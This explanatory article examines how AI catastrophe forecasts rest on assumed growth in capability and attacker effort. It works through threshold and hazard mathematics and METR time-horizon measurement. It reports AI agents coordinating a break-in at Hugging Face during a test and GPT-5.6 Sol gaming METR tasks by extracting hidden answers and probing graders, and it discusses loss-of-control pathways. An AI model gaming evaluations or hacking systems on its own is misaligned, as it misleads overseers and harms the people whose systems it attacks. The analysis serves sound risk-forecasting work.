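# How forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on assumed exponential growth in capability and attacker effort

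## What a growth-based catastrophe forecast assumes

A forecast of AI catastrophe estimates whether, and how soon, artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. Many of these forecasts start from a current measurement, such as the length of task an AI model can complete, and assume exponential growth, meaning that it will keep doubling at regular intervals. Some assume growth without giving a rate. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". An agent is an AI program that works through a long task without a person directing each step, and a botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions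 of dollars.

Amodei's worry grew out of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that around 1,200 agents began communicating on a message board and 700 of them coordinated the attack. Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm that is roughly as misaligned, meaning as prone to pursue goals its makers never intended.

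Several things would have to keep growing for Amodei's forecast to be right. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, put his claim to security professionals. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, and expensive, because the internet runs across so many different networks and technologies. The agents would have to get much better at breaking into systems of every kind. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the running costs. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines almost for free, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power, so the computing power it can reach would have to grow too. The misalignment and the world's defences would also have to stay roughly where they are. Amodei states the assumption about misalignment openly but doesn't mention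 defenders in that passage.

### The parts of the forecast

Taken apart, the warning has five pieces, and any growth-based forecast needs all of them in some form:

- A quantity that somebody can observe or measure today. Here it is what the agents managed to do to Hugging Face.
- A growth law, the rule for how that quantity changes. Amodei writes of an "accelerating rate" and gives no figure for it in the passage.
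- A link from the quantity to harm. Better agents have to turn into a captured internet.
- A definition of catastrophe, in this case the botnet and its hundreds of billions of dollars.
- An end date, which falls between March and September 2027.

This forecast assumes faster-than-exponential growth. Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, the doubling time will shorten, and growth will be what forecasters call superexponential. Even the weaker assumption of exponential growth could be wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasts of human-level AI for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say their analysis largely assumes that the current trajectory of investment, scaling and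 improvement will persist. They add that a technical plateau, computing bottlenecks, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could disrupt it.

The link between capability and harm gets less attention than the growth law and may matter more. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, insist that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. To get from a test score to harm, a forecaster has to lay out the causal steps in between and estimate how likely and how damaging each path is. Greg Notch of the security company Expel similarly told Sabin that the botnet was "far-fetched" and that nobody had shown the steps between the concept and the reality.

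But a very costly attack may need no further growth. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because the agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. On Dhamani's account, even a lot of growth might not let attackers reach the whole internet, so the two could disagree about the danger even if they agreed on every trend.

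### Thresholds and hazards

A threshold model describes something like a bath filling from a tap. The floor stays dry until the water reaches the rim, and anyone who knows the water's depth, the rim's height and how fast the bath is filling can work out when it will overflow. A hazard model describes something like driving to work. Every trip, including the first, carries a small chance of a crash. Ice raises that chance, good brakes lower it, and the chance of having had at least one crash grows with each trip.

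In a threshold model, the growth rate determines when the catastrophe happens. Slower growth delays it but doesn't prevent it unless growth stops before reaching the threshold. In a hazard model, there is already some risk of catastrophe today, and growth raises that risk each year. Some risk would remain even if growth stopped.

Amodei's botnet claim is about a threshold, the point at which a swarm becomes capable of something, with the damage rising further after that. He had made another threshold claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, which said that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away. As evidence, he cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Forecasters call this measurement a time horizon. Amodei describes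 powerful AI as a "country of geniuses" and doesn't define it in hours, so a forecaster still has to decide how long a time horizon would count as powerful AI.

The safety policies of AI companies mostly follow the threshold pattern too, requiring certain protections once a model passes a certain level on a test of dangerous capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that nobody following this pattern measures the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the protections reduce it. Their alternative is closer to a hazard model. It estimates the expected yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack with little or no AI, with AI as capable as it was at the time, and with AI that reliably solves every task in the chosen tests. It contains no growth law, so a reader who wants a forecast has to add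 a date at which AI reaches that last level.

Some work combines both patterns. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. They argue that the main obstacle to a devastating worm is the "elite exploit", break-in code that works on widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything and takes deep control of a machine. Their threshold is an AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers build one in three months of full-time effort. Some risk exists each year even below this threshold, but the median respondent in their survey put the probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly three times as high if AI crossed it.

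They also asked when AI would cross that threshold. The median cybersecurity expert said 2031, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because AI models got much better at writing exploits in 2026.

### Capability and attacker effort

Capability is what one system can do. Attacker effort is the number of actors trying to cause harm with it, the number of attempts they make, and the time, money or computation they spend on each attempt. The term also fits the Hugging Face agents, although no human attacker was behind them. Running another thousand copies of the same agent produces many more attempts without making any copy more skilled.

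Attacker effort can rise suddenly even when capability does not. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. The leak made the exploits available to other people without improving them. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively.

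Capability can also jump while attackers benefit little. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was far better at developing exploits than earlier models, but when Halstead and Righetti wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. They therefore judge that the world has not crossed their threshold, but find it hard to rule out that an equally capable model without restrictions would cross it.

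In practice, growth in capability and growth in attacker effort tend to reinforce each other. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, describes AI tools that cut the time, cost and expertise a cyberattack takes. The malicious intent already existed, but better tools make each attempt more likely to succeed and, by making attempts cheaper, encourage more of them. Money still limits attackers, and Lee's point about computing power applies here. He adds that attackers who rent a commercial model depend on a company that can monitor them and cut them off, while those who run an open model must pay for the computing themselves.

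Murray and colleagues separately estimate how many actors there are, how often each one attacks per year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They call AI's contribution uplift, and distinguish uplift in efficacy (more attacks succeed), in volume (attackers launch more of them) and in targets (attackers can go after larger and better defended victims). No single factor dominated across their nine models, and AI helped with both the quantity and the quality of attacks. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. But if the finding about quantity and quality is even roughly right, a forecast that extrapolates capability alone leaves out part of the growth.

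### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm. Loss of control means AI systems do harm that nobody asked for and that the people in charge fail to prevent. Amodei lists them as separate risks, and his botnet belongs under loss of control because the swarm he describes acts on its own misaligned goals. In another 2026 essay, he wrote that cyber risks are here, biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind".

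Forecasts of misuse depend on growth in the capabilities ordinary attackers can obtain, and on the extra attempts that follow. They do not need the number of malicious people to double every few months. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, and then better security made this much harder. People willing to launch such attacks probably still exist. A misuse forecast therefore has to extrapolate the decline in the skill an attack requires, and a model that stays behind safeguards reduces that requirement less than one would expect from its test scores.

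Forecasts of loss of control depend on the capability of the most advanced systems, whether or not criminals use them. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) gives an early and very explicit version. It describes an AI that improves itself repeatedly until it could dominate humanity, and it names six conditions that must all hold for catastrophe to follow. Such runaway improvement must be possible, and somebody must build the AI that starts it. Containment must fail, and so must human attempts to give the AI safe goals. The AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Faster growth in capability makes the early conditions easier to meet and containment harder. It does not determine whether the AI's goals are safe, so a forecast of catastrophe based on growth alone assumes, without saying so,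 that they are unsafe.

An AI with bad goals also needs a way to cause damage. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) complains that accounts of loss of control don't specify the mechanism, while the routes to harm through misuse have been catalogued at length. The later break-in at Hugging Face showed one concrete mechanism on a small scale. But it happened during a hacking test, and Sabin reports that the testers had switched off the agents' safety classifiers, so it is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use.

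### Calculations and judgements

Some forecasts are calculated from written inputs and a written rule for combining them, so a critic can change one input and see how the answer changes. Others are probabilities that a person states based on overall judgment. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, whom *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's alignment lead, gave such a probability that AI will kill all humans. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate may rest on a growth assumption, but nobody else can remove that assumption and see how the number changes. Amodei's botnet warning can't be tested this way either, and it gives no probability.

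Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* responds to Amodei with a case from 1942. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that they could not. Such a calculation is a good standard to hold people to, but it relied on physics, and no comparable equations exist for what a swarm of AI agents will do.

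Even calculated forecasts of AI risk depend on judgement. Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk from worms in two ways. Their model combines how capable attackers are, how willing they are and how much damage a worm does, and it implies that AI past their threshold would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major attack. In case the model was wrong, they also surveyed people for direct estimates of the overall risk, which rose three- to fivefold. The two approaches agree on the rough size of the problem, but they are hardly independent, because the survey also supplied some of the model's inputs and its 17 to 21 respondents per round had all read an earlier version of the report.

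### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

The word "catastrophe" covers very different amounts of harm in this literature, over very different periods.

| Source | Harm in question | Period | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | A botnet across the entire internet, hundreds of billions of dollars | 6–12 months | A stated worry, no probability |
| Halstead and Righetti | At least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more | The year 2026 | Survey probabilities, with and without better AI |
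| Murray and colleagues | Economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with no line for catastrophe | Per year | Calculated expected damage |
| Hubinger, in Tom's Hardware | The death of all humans | Ten years | A stated probability |
| Barrett and Baum | A "major global catastrophe", deliberately left undefined | None | Conditions, no numbers |

A $10 billion worm would be another NotPetya, terrible for the companies it hit and barely noticeable to most people. Amodei's botnet would cost at least twenty times as much, which also exceeds the $100 billion or so that Halstead and Righetti give for worst-case versions of the 2017 worms. Even one author can mean different things by catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the danger in Amodei's January essay as "civilization-level damage", which is far worse than a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. In their model, Barrett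 and Baum do not count humanity losing control of its future as a catastrophe unless the AI then does something catastrophic, though many people would.

A forecast's date also depends on which milestone the forecaster ties the catastrophe to. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both milestones describe AI progress and involve no harm, but choosing one over the other can shift the forecast catastrophe by 69 years, even if the assumed growth rate stays the same.

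The end date is just as easy to get wrong. Tom's Hardware quoted Hubinger's sentence about the next decade but, just above it, paraphrased him as giving a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. The paraphrase shortens the period from ten years to about four. If the risk were spread evenly, that would more than double the risk in each year.

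## How the growth rate changes the answer

A modest change in the assumed growth rate shifts the date that a threshold model predicts by months or years. In a hazard model, the same change can raise the probability of catastrophe from a few per cent to near certainty.

### The crossing date

Suppose a capability stands at level C₀ today and doubles every D months. After D months it stands at 2C₀, after 2D months at 4C₀, and after t months at C₀ × 2^(t/D). If danger begins at level C*, the crossing happens when 2^(t/D) = C*/C₀. Taking logarithms to base 2 and multiplying by D gives the date:

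t = D × log₂(C*/C₀)

The logarithm counts the doublings between today's level and the threshold, and D is how long each one takes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates when a model would reach a time horizon of one month of human work, or about 167 working hours. OpenAI's o1 model had a time horizon of 39 minutes. One month is 257 times longer, which takes about 8 doublings. At 218 days per doubling, a model would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release.

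If each doubling took twice as long, the wait would grow by another 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half its measured value, AI would need one extra doubling, which takes 0.6 years. An error in the doubling time D changes the whole wait in proportion, while a factor-k error in C₀ or C* moves the date by only D × log₂(k). The measured horizon would have to be 257 times too high to delay the crossing as much as doubling D would.

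This helps because forecasters don't know the current level of capability or the danger threshold precisely. METR (2026) reports that its time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, which shifts the date by one doubling time. The threshold is even less certain. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees finish onboarding in roughly that time, and partly because a system with that horizon intuitively seemed transformative and potentially dangerous. If the danger instead starts at a year of work, the date comes about two years later.

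Some factors are larger. METR (2026), a separate note by one of the paper's main authors, reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the AI has to look at a screen and operate it. If a catastrophe required that skill, the crossing would come three to four years later at a seven-month doubling time.

Errors in the levels also matter more, relative to the wait, as the threshold gets closer. Amodei's botnet warning gives a window of 6 to 12 months. If the relevant skill doubles every 4 months, that allows for 1.5 to 3 doublings, so the window is right only if the agents need to become roughly 3 to 8 times better. If they need to become 100 times better, the wait is about 27 months.

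The same thing has happened to the one-month milestone. The METR note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the central estimate implies a 36-month wait for a one-month horizon, and the interval implies a wait of 21 to 46 months. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts the central wait to 20 months, so the starting level now matters about as much as the growth rate. Forecasters fit a line through many models, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, so the METR author still considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon.

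The formula assumes that D stays fixed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that "doubling time" becomes ambiguous when growth is speeding up. In one of its examples, a system whose current growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months actually doubles in 3.9 months.

In some models, the growth rate determines whether a threshold is crossed at all. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker and a defender in the financial system, and identifies the growth rate of offensive AI capability as the number that determines which side of every threshold the system is on. It adds that tests of AI models will eventually have to estimate this rate.

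### Adding up a growing hazard

A hazard model gives a probability of catastrophe over a period rather than a crossing to solve for. In a short time dt, a world that has so far escaped catastrophe has a probability λ dt of suffering one, where λ is the hazard rate. The probability of having escaped, S, therefore falls by λS dt. Integrating over the whole period gives S = e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H).

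*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can first happen in a later month only if it hasn't already happened.

Now let the hazard start at λ₀ and grow exponentially at rate g, so that it equals λ₀e^(gt) at time t. Adding it up from today to time T gives:

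H(T) = λ₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g

Without growth, this reduces to λ₀T. If the hazard doubles several times over the period, about half of H falls within the final doubling time and about three quarters within the final two. Such a forecast therefore depends mostly on its last years, which are furthest from the evidence.

Gan's main scenario is even more lopsided. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the period is the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability at 75%, which corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39. Gan spreads that over the period so that three quarters of it falls in the last three months, and the hazard climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. Held at 1.20 for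 one month, it gives a probability of about 70%.) Gan says these numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates.

### A five-year example

In the table below, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year in every case, and only the doubling time differs. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

| Hazard doubles every | Growth in hazard over 5 years | H over 5 years | P within 1 year | P within 5 years | P within 10 years |
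|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 0.005 | 0.10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 32-fold | 0.045 | 0.14% | 4% | 77% |
| 7 months | 380-fold | 0.32 | 0.19% | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 4 months | 32,768-fold | 15.8 | 0.34% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

All four rows start from the same conditions today, and after a year they would still be very hard to tell apart. After five years they range from negligible risk to near-certain catastrophe. The bottom row is hard to take literally, because by the end the average wait for a catastrophe would be 11 days. Anyone who finds that absurd probably doubts the shape of the curve, in which the hazard keeps doubling for so long.

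Slow growth makes much less difference. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also sets today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, but its hazard is of human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss, from any human-made cause. In its model, technology grows at 2% a year and the hazard grows with it, doubling about every 35 years. Over ten years, H is 0.011, compared with 0.010 with no growth. The growth assumption dominates the answer only when the forecast period contains many doublings.

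If H is far below 1 at every growth rate, the probability of catastrophe is always tiny. With a starting hazard of one in a hundred million a year, the probability over five years is less than 0.02% even with the four-month doubling time. If H is far above 1 at every growth rate, catastrophe is always close to certain. With a starting hazard of 100% a year, the probability over five years is more than 99% even without growth.

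P is most sensitive to proportional changes in H between these extremes. A small proportional change in H changes P by that proportion times He^(−H), which is largest when H = 1 and P is about 63%. At that point, raising H by 10% adds nearly four percentage points to P. A small change in the growth rate g can change H greatly, because g is in an exponent, where it is multiplied by the length of the period.

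The five-year probability also depends on the starting hazard, λ₀. In the seven-month row, making λ₀ ten times smaller cuts the probability from 27% to 3%, and making it ten times larger raises it to 96%. The date when catastrophe becomes more likely than not is less sensitive to λ₀, which is consistent with the threshold result, where errors in the level did little harm. That date comes after 8.9 years if the hazard doubles yearly, 5.7 years if it doubles every 7 months, and 3.5 years if it doubles every 4 months. Making λ₀ ten times smaller delays the seven-month date by D × log₂(10), or 1.9 years. The five-year probabilities vary so much because five years falls within the range of these dates.

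### Faster growth over a fixed distance

Faster growth raises the risk in this example because the risk is measured over a fixed five years. If we instead measure the risk up to the point where the hazard reaches a given level, λ₁, the same formula becomes H = (λ₁ − λ₀)/g, and faster growth *lowers* the total. The risk before the hazard reaches 32 times today's level is about 4% if the hazard doubles yearly, but only 1.5% if it doubles every 4 months, because the world spends less time reaching that level.

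Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this to argue for faster technological progress. In their example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%, because the world skips ten years of exposure. The argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, which happens in their model because richer societies spend more on safety. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high.

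Whether speed helps also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes state hazard, which comes from having a model of a certain capability in the world and accumulates every month, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model and accumulates with each gain in capability. Slower growth to a given capability means more months of state hazard but the same step hazard. A forecast for a fixed number of years can hide this, since slow growth looks safe partly because capability hasn't risen much by the end of the period.

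### Averaging over growth rates

If a forecaster is unsure of the growth rate and considers the three growing cases in the five-year example equally likely, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their probabilities, about 44%. Calculating from only the middle growth rate, a seven-month doubling time, gives 27%, which is too low.

The gap comes almost entirely from the fast case, which contributes 33 of the 44 percentage points. In practice, then, the disagreement is about how much weight to give a four-month doubling time. If that case gets 10% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the average falls to about 24%.

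The result also depends on what is averaged, and two shortcuts give wrong answers. Averaging the three doubling times first gives 7.7 months and a probability of 19%. Averaging the cumulative hazards gives an H of 5.4 and a probability above 99%, because the very large hazard in the fast case dominates the average, even though a probability can't exceed 100%.

Averaging over possible growth rates raises the probability of catastrophe when the middle case looks fairly safe and lowers it when the middle case makes catastrophe look almost certain. Over ten years, for example, the middle case gives almost 100%, but the average is about 92% because yearly doubling leaves some chance of avoiding catastrophe.

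Threshold models have a similar problem. If the threshold is 8 doublings away, the crossing comes after 96, 56 or 32 months, for doubling times of 12, 7 and 4 months respectively. Using only the middle case makes a crossing within five years certain, while weighting the three cases equally gives it a probability of two thirds.

The average wait can be even more misleading, because the wait is inversely proportional to the growth rate and a small chance of very slow growth can dominate the average. Li and colleagues found an extreme example in a model where AI research speeds itself up until capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If the exponent governing the speed-up could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait is infinite, even though the runaway is certain for every positive exponent. They stress that their numbers aren't forecasts of AI development, but ordinary forecasts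 with uncertain growth have a similar problem, so a median date or a probability by a deadline is usually more informative than an average date.

### From capability growth to hazard growth

The five-year example assumes a doubling time for the hazard, which nobody measures directly. Researchers measure capability, so a forecaster needs a rule for converting capability into hazard.

The simplest flexible rule makes the hazard λ proportional to a power of capability, C^a. If capability grows at rate g, the hazard grows at rate a × g and doubles every D/a, where D is capability's doubling time. Doubling capability doubles the hazard if a is 1, quadruples it if a is 2, and raises it by about 41% if a is 0.5.

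Forecasters who agree on the capability trend can still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe if they assume different values of a. Suppose capability doubles every 7 months and the risk again starts at 0.1% a year. The five-year probability of catastrophe is then about 3% if a is 0.5, 27% if a is 1, and almost 100% if a is 2.

The exponent also depends on how capability is measured, so an exponent from one measure can't be applied to another. Gan cites a finding that the computation used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A hazard that doubles every seven months would have an exponent of about 0.86 against training computation, but 1 against a capability measure that also doubles every seven months.

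Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this power rule, so with safety policy held fixed, their hazard grows at the growth rate of technology multiplied by the exponent. In their simulation they set the exponent to 1. They chose this value, together with other parameters, to match a hazard of 0.1% today and to make the rise and fall of the risk easy to see, rather than estimating it from data.

There are good reasons to doubt that *a* is 1 for time horizons. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs human help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix. If ordinary useful work doesn't grow in proportion to time horizon, there is little reason to expect the risk of catastrophe to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the growth rate of the gap between what AI can do and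 what people can control is not itself a probability of catastrophe.

The power rule may be wrong. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model human extinction caused by the side effects of rapid growth after AI has taken over decision-making. They start from a hazard that rises with a power of consumption, then adopt two milder rules for their calculations. Under one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard each year instead of multiplying it. Under the other, the hazard approaches a ceiling.

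In the five-year example, a logarithmic rule gives a much lower probability of catastrophe. If each doubling of capability adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard and capability doubles every 4 months, the hazard reaches 1.6% a year by the end. The probability of catastrophe over the five years is then about 4%. The power rule with an exponent of 1 gave almost 100% for the same capability trend.

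Choosing between these rules, or estimating *a*, would require comparable records of harm at several levels of capability. It may be possible to compile such records for common cybercrime, but none exist for catastrophes, so forecasters have to infer the link between capability and harm from smaller harms and from the steps an attack requires.

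## Measured capability growth and the choice of yardstick

Forecasters who need a growth rate for AI capability often take it from METR's time horizon, usually as one doubling every seven months. That figure depends on choices such as which tasks to test, how often a model must succeed at them and how many years of data to use. Each choice is a calibration criterion, an observation or judgement to which a forecaster fits the free parameters of a forecasting model. Some of these choices hardly affect the forecast, but others move it by a year or more.

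### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task after asking them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) presents the current set of 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

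AI models then attempt every task several times, and METR fits a separate success curve for each model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, β is roughly 0.6, so its 80% horizon is a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours.

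Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h for the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line. Each equal step on a logarithmic scale multiplies h by the same factor, so a straight line means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, is the source of the seven-month figure and adds that growth may have sped up since 2024. METR found that exponential growth fits the data much better than linear growth, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits the same data with a curve that levels off.

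The time horizon describes how hard a task is for a person. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

### How far back the data should go

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times, depending on where the data start.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
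|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,300-fold |

A forecaster can choose either the top row or the bottom one without disputing any of the measurements. Sarma and colleagues show how this choice changes the expected date of a fairly near milestone. AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend holds, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persists.

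The long window has more data and covers several changes in how companies build AI. The short windows contain few models, and each model's horizon is very uncertain. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's error bars for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. If the measurements can't clearly separate two such models released 15 months apart, a slope based on two years of data deserves some suspicion.

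The argument for using a short window is that AI development may have changed so fundamentally that the early data no longer describe it. Even then, the fast period could be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and can't keep up that pace once this training takes up a sizable share of their computing budget.

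Measurements from early 2026 fit the faster trend better. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public tracker on 19 December 2025, and the January table put its horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 140 days later. The three doubling times predict a horizon of about 9, 11 or 16 hours after that interval, and METR's reading for Mythos was at least 16. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making forecasts for the year, the author thought those for software engineering were much too conservative. But two noisy readings can't settle which trend is right, and one unusually good model would produce the same result.

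The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend.

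### How reliable the model must be

A 50% success rate is a convenient point to read off a curve, but there is no reason to think danger begins there. It is also an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can retry freely would benefit on the mixed third but not on the tasks the model always fails.

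The right success rate to measure against depends on the attack. A criminal who tries the same trick on thousands of poorly protected companies can do well with a low success rate, but someone who must complete ten steps in a row without a mistake needs a much higher rate on each step. If each step independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole sequence works about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it works about once in a thousand attempts.

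METR can't measure very high reliability. It says a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of task length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Even the 80% horizon is less certain than it looks, because METR calculates it from the same two numbers, h and β, as the 50% horizon. In the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant said estimates of 80% horizons from the public data would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

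The two levels have very similar trends, so a stricter requirement lowers the starting point without much changing the growth rate. This delays reaching any given threshold by a fixed number of doublings.

### Corrections to the curve

In March 2026 METR corrected its method of fitting the success curves by removing a penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, the penalty had pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks, where the test has few results to constrain the curve. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, so the 89-day doubling time METR published before the correction is probably a bit too short.

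Other defensible measurement choices also matter most for the newest models. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on METR's corrected curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model scored highly on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

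The formula can also lower a model's horizon when its results strictly improve. If someone edits Opus 4.6's results so that it never fails a task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks made the original curve shallow, and without them the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

Most of the alternatives METR tried give lower 50% horizons for recent models, but the results stay within METR's wide error bars. An error that inflates only the newest models' horizons also makes growth look faster than it is. For example, if the measured horizon doubles eight times in two years, the measured doubling time is about 91 days. If the last measurement is 40% too high and the first is right, the true doubling time is about 97 days. That six-day difference matters, but much less than the choice between doubling times of 89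 and 196 days.

### What counts as success

How evaluators score cheating can matter more than any of these corrections. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to get a better score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it.

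METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

Treating cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how much honest work a model can do. It is less clearly right for forecasting cyberattacks, where the skill that matters is finding unintended ways into a system. But 270 hours is not a credible measure of that skill either, because a model can reach the answer to a long task through a quick exploit.

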